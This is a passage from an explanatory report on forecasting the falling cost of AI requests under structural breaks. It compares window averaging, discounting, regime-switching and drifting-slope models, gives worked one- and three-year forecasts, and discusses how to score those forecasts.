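|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 quarters | 0.115 | 0.202 | 0.476 |
| Last four quarters | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average over windows | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.305 |
| Discounting by 20% a quarter | 0.143 | 0.169 | 0.291 |

For the moderate slowdown, averaging and discounting beat the best single window and come close to the best possible weighting, and neither uses the break date. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes a result by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich that the ideal weights after one sharp break are constant on each side of it. Here, each quarter after the break would get about four times the weight of a quarter before it, for a typical error of 0.164. For the large slowdown, neither method adjusts enough, and discarding the old data is better.

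These differences matter more at long horizons because an error in the rate accumulates with each quarter. For the moderate slowdown, averaging over windows instead of using all the data lowers the squared forecast error by 6% one quarter ahead and by 22% three years ahead.

### Correcting the level

A trend line fitted to past costs may lie above or below the latest cost. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a simple remedy called an intercept correction. If the latest cost is 50% above the line, the forecaster raises every forecast by 50% and keeps the line's slope.

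This correction works well after a level shift, such as the exit of a cheap supplier. But if the gap is temporary, the correction carries it into every later forecast. The random walk with drift makes the correction automatically.

Correcting a forecast's level does little to correct for a change in slope. In the invented series at the start, where the decline slowed from 50% to 25% per quarter, a forecaster who corrected the level in quarter 4 would predict $0.006 for quarter 15. The actual cost was $0.51, about 86 times as much.

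Hendry has also suggested models that adapt to a new slope almost at once, for example by assuming that the latest change will repeat. But one quarter's change is very noisy. With s = 0.4, that noise alone could put a three-year forecast off by a factor of about 120.

### Switching and drifting rates

A regime-switching model allows an earlier rate to return. The forecaster specifies two or more rates, estimates the chance of moving between them each quarter, and calculates the probability that each rate applies now. Suppose costs fall either 47% or 32% per quarter, with a 10% chance of switching each quarter, and the slow rate applies today. The next three years would include, on average, about eight slow quarters and four fast ones. In the central forecast, costs fall about 290-fold, compared with 100-fold if the slow rate lasts and 2,000-fold if the fast one returns immediately and stays.

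Estimating those switching probabilities requires a record with several switches. The AI price record has at most one or two possible switches, so the 10% would be a guess.

In another type of model, the slope drifts a little every quarter instead of jumping. The Kalman filter then updates the estimated slope by a fixed share of each forecast error. If costs fall 0.1 log points less than expected and the share is 20%, the estimated decline slows by 0.02 log points per quarter.

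Over a long record, this amounts to discounting old data by 20% a quarter. The best share depends on how much the slope moves relative to the noise. With s = 0.4, a share of 20% is best if the slope's quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.09. Over two years, such shocks typically move the slope by 0.25, again about the gap between declines of 47% and 32%.

### What comparative studies found

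*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) analyses a random walk whose drift changes once, the closest match to the example above. With 100 observations and no break, averaging forecasts over estimation windows raised the squared error by only about 1% of the noise variance. With a recent break as large as the noise, averaging lowered it by about a third of that variance.

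They also compared averaging with estimating the break date by Bai and Perron's method and discarding all earlier data. Averaging did better for breaks up to three quarters of the size of the noise, and discarding did better when the break was as large as the noise. The slowdown from 47% to 32% is about 0.6 times the assumed noise, which favours averaging. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had errors about 3% smaller than discarding and was significantly better for eight of them.

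*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) reports larger gains. It tested several methods on 94 British and 97 American economic series, against a benchmark that used the whole sample and ignored breaks. Averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 8% to 10% for the British series, 33 of which had changes according to a break test. The test found far fewer changes in the American series, where the results ranged from 3% worse to 5% better, depending on the period.

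In monitoring, the forecaster tests for a break every period and, after detecting one, gradually moves to a model based on later data. This reduced errors in the British series by only 2% to 3%, because small breaks are hard to detect and large ones are detected late, but it rarely made forecasts much worse.

How well discounting worked depended on its speed. On the British series, a discount of 5% a quarter did nearly as well as averaging. A blend of 10%, 20% and 30% discounts did worse than the benchmark on average, and its error on one American series was almost 16 times the benchmark's. But in simulations with frequent breaks, where the series simply varied around an average, as changes in log cost might, this faster blend was usually the best method. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* suggests blending a narrower range of discounts, which reduces the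 dependence on one choice.

Newer methods use the data to choose the window. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that this sacrificed little accuracy when the series was stable and could reduce errors by at least 28% after a break or during gradual drift. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) found that adaptive windows reacted faster than fixed ones, which mix old and new data for about one window's length after a break. But comparing windows by their past forecasts requires holding back some data, which is hard with only a dozen quarterly prices. For AI costs, plain averaging is therefore a sensible default unless outside evidence points to a large break at a known date.

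### Breaks that have not happened yet

All these methods address past breaks. No test on past data can find a break that will happen next year. Pesaran and Timmermann note that if a break might occur during the forecast period, the forecaster needs a probability distribution for the new rate.

A drifting slope is the simplest way to include that possibility. Suppose a random shock with standard deviation τ changes the slope each quarter and is never undone. A shock in the first quarter of an h-quarter forecast affects all h changes in cost, a shock in the second affects h − 1, and a shock in the last affects one. Together they add a variance of

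τ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) ≈ τ²h³/3

to the forecast of log cost. The approximation is good for large h. For 12 quarters, the exact sum is 650 and the approximation gives 576.

The full error variance is then approximately

s²h + Vh² + τ²h³/3,

where V is the variance of the error in today's estimated slope. The first two terms are those of the constant-rate formula given earlier, where V is s²/m. Doubling the horizon doubles the first term, quadruples the second and multiplies the third by eight.

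Rare jumps can produce the same variance as steady drift, but the distribution has a different shape. A 5% chance each quarter of a slope change with a standard deviation of 0.4 has the same variance as drift with τ = 0.09. It also implies a 54% chance of no break in three years and a small chance of one large enough to make the forecast badly wrong.

### A forecast for one and three years

The forecasts below are for the company's $10 request. All three models assume 12 quarterly observations, noise of 0.4 per quarter and no floor under the cost.

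The constant-rate model uses Roodman and Bye's average decline of 13x per year. The age-dependent model assumes that AI first reached the required performance level a year ago. The decline in cost slows evenly to 32% per quarter over the next year, following the pattern described earlier, and then stays at that rate. The drifting model also starts at 13x per year, but its slope moves with τ = 0.09 per quarter. The ranges should contain the actual cost 80% of the time if the assumptions hold.

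| Model | Cost after one year | 80% range | Cost after three years | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 77 cents | 24 cents to $2.51 | 0.46 cents | 0.04 to 5.6 cents |
| Age-dependent rate | $1.07 | 33 cents to $3.49 | 4.9 cents | 0.4 to 60 cents |
| Drifting rate | 77 cents | 17 cents to $3.50 | 0.46 cents | 0.006 to 37 cents |

After one year, the three ranges largely overlap, so the choice of model hardly matters. After three years, the age-dependent model's central forecast is about 11 times those of the other two models, and the drifting model's range is far wider than the constant-rate model's. Future changes in the slope account for 17% of the drifting model's variance after one year and 44% after three.

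The ranges are still too narrow in some respects because they treat the noise as known. The age-dependent range also assumes that the pattern of slowing is known and that the error in the average rate is the same as in the constant-rate model. Adding drift to the age-dependent model would widen its range further.

After three years, a request has a 66% chance of costing less than the company's one-cent target under the constant-rate model, 59% under the drifting-rate model and 21% under the age-dependent model. Weighting the models equally gives 49%. Giving half the weight to the age-dependent model, because the evidence for slowing with age is better than the evidence for a change by calendar date, gives 42%. The weights are a judgement, but using them means the forecast includes the company's uncertainty about which model is right.

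The central figures are medians, but a budget may need the mean, because actual costs can be ten times higher or lower than forecast and the overrun would add far more money than the saving would remove. Under the constant-rate model, the median after three years is 0.46 cents and the mean is 3.1 cents.

### Information from outside the series

A forecaster can learn little about future breaks from the price series alone, but can learn more by predicting the effects of algorithms, hardware and margins separately and multiplying the results. With Gundlach and colleagues' yearly factors for mathematics (3.3x for algorithms, 1.4x for hardware and 2.5x for margins), the $10 request would cost 0.6 cents after three years. If competition reduced margins for only one more year, it would cost 4.1 cents.

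Forecasters also have to combine the uncertainty in the components. Suppose the standard deviations after three years, in log cost, are 1.0 for algorithms, 0.3 for hardware and 0.5 for margins. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 1.16, or a factor of 3.2. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1.8, or a factor of 6. Some correlation is likely, since a fall in AI investment would slow both chip development and the algorithmic progress that depends on scale.

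According to Pplware, Epoch AI's comparison with older technologies found that costs fell by 1.05x per year for American household electricity (1892–1973), 1.16x for lithium-ion batteries (1991–2024), 1.51x for computation (1940–2001) and 1.84x for DNA sequencing (2001–2025). None of the four averaged a twofold decline per year over its full record.

A forecaster can use such rates to temper an estimate based on a short record. Suppose that, before seeing AI prices, the forecaster expected a long-run rate like that of DNA sequencing, with a standard deviation of 1 in the yearly log slope. Twelve quarters of prices falling 13x per year, with noise of 0.4, would raise the expected rate most of the way to 13x, to 9.2x. The $10 request would then cost 1.3 cents after three years. This forecast depends on how relevant the older technologies are to AI, and Epoch AI acknowledges that those technologies'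 prices describe more uniform products than AI prices do.

Their histories also suggest how large a break might be. The genome costs given earlier imply that the log slope steepened by about 0.35 per quarter when new machines arrived and flattened by about 0.30 when the gains ran out. Both changes are slightly smaller than the typical jump of 0.4 in the rare-breaks example. But DNA sequencing is an extreme case, and a forecaster who used only famous breaks would expect too many breaks.

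Cost floors matter most at the low end of a forecast range. If half a cent of the request's cost can never fall, the constant-rate forecast after three years rises from 0.46 cents to 0.96 cents, and its range becomes 0.54 to 6.1 cents. The chance that the cost will be below one cent falls from 66% to 52%. With a floor of one cent, the company could not reach its target at any rate of decline.

Forecasters using an experience curve must also choose whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter for electrolysers. The two main designs are alkaline and PEM, which uses a membrane and scarce metals such as platinum and iridium. In the paper's main case, both have a learning rate of 20%, so halving the cost takes about three doublings of cumulative capacity.

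If experience with each design lowers the cost of the others, PEM starts with a shared base of about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline, and doubling that base takes a lot of construction. Cutting the cost of PEM stacks, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt then requires about $60 billion of investment in stacks. If only experience with PEM lowers its cost, the base is about 1 gigawatt, so the first doublings come quickly and the same reduction takes about $3 billion.

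For a target of $100 per kilowatt, the estimates are more than $890 billion and about $41 billion. The learning rate does not explain the difference. Atouife and Jenkins find smaller but still important differences for the rest of the plant, depending on whether builders learn from projects worldwide or only from those in their own region. They recommend running several learning structures instead of relying on one default.

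The same problem would arise with a new type of AI model. Suppose developers have served 99 units of older models and one unit of the new type, and then serve nine more of the new type. With the 54% learning rate from the earlier illustration, the new type's cost falls 13-fold if only its own use counts towards learning. If all use counts equally, cumulative use rises by only 9% and the cost falls by about a tenth. The forecast therefore depends on how much of the older models' software, hardware and training methods carries over to the new type.

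### How to score the forecasts

Before the outcome is known, the forecaster should decide which test to use, what score to require, how to choose the cheapest model and how to treat discounts. Otherwise it is too easy to later pick a price series that matches the forecast.

Errors should be measured in log cost, so that a forecast of twice the actual cost counts the same as a forecast of half the actual cost. Lafond and colleagues also divided each error by the standard deviation their model predicted, which makes errors comparable between stable and volatile technologies and between short and long horizons. If the model's forecast ranges are right, the scaled errors should have a mean square of about 1, and the 80% ranges should contain about 80% of outcomes.

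Coverage alone rewards caution, because a very wide range nearly always contains the outcome. A logarithmic score penalises both misses and needless width. For a normal distribution of log cost with standard deviation σ, the score is

−ln σ − z²/2,

leaving out a constant, where z is the error divided by σ. Higher is better. The table scores the three-year forecasts above against three possible outcomes.

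| Actual cost after three years | Constant rate | Age-dependent rate | Drifting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | −0.67 | −1.35 | −1.23 |
| 3 cents | −1.14 | −0.70 | −1.38 |
| 50 cents | −3.55 | −1.38 | −2.17 |

The drifting model and the constant-rate model have the same central forecast. The drifting model scores worse when that forecast is nearly right and much better when it is far off. One outcome cannot show which model is better, since even a good model sometimes makes a large error.

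Hindcasts provide more outcomes, but forecasts made a quarter apart share most of the same shocks, so their errors are not independent. Lafond and colleagues accounted for this by simulating many datasets of the same size from their model and checking whether the real errors looked typical of the simulated ones.

Roodman's consistent measurements start in 2023 and provide 12 quarterly changes. Estimating a rate requires at least four, so a forecaster can make five one-year hindcasts, of which at most two do not overlap. The record is too short for a three-year hindcast. Until the record is longer, forecasters can test their one-year ranges on AI prices, but they have to judge their three-year ranges by how similar models performed on older technologies.
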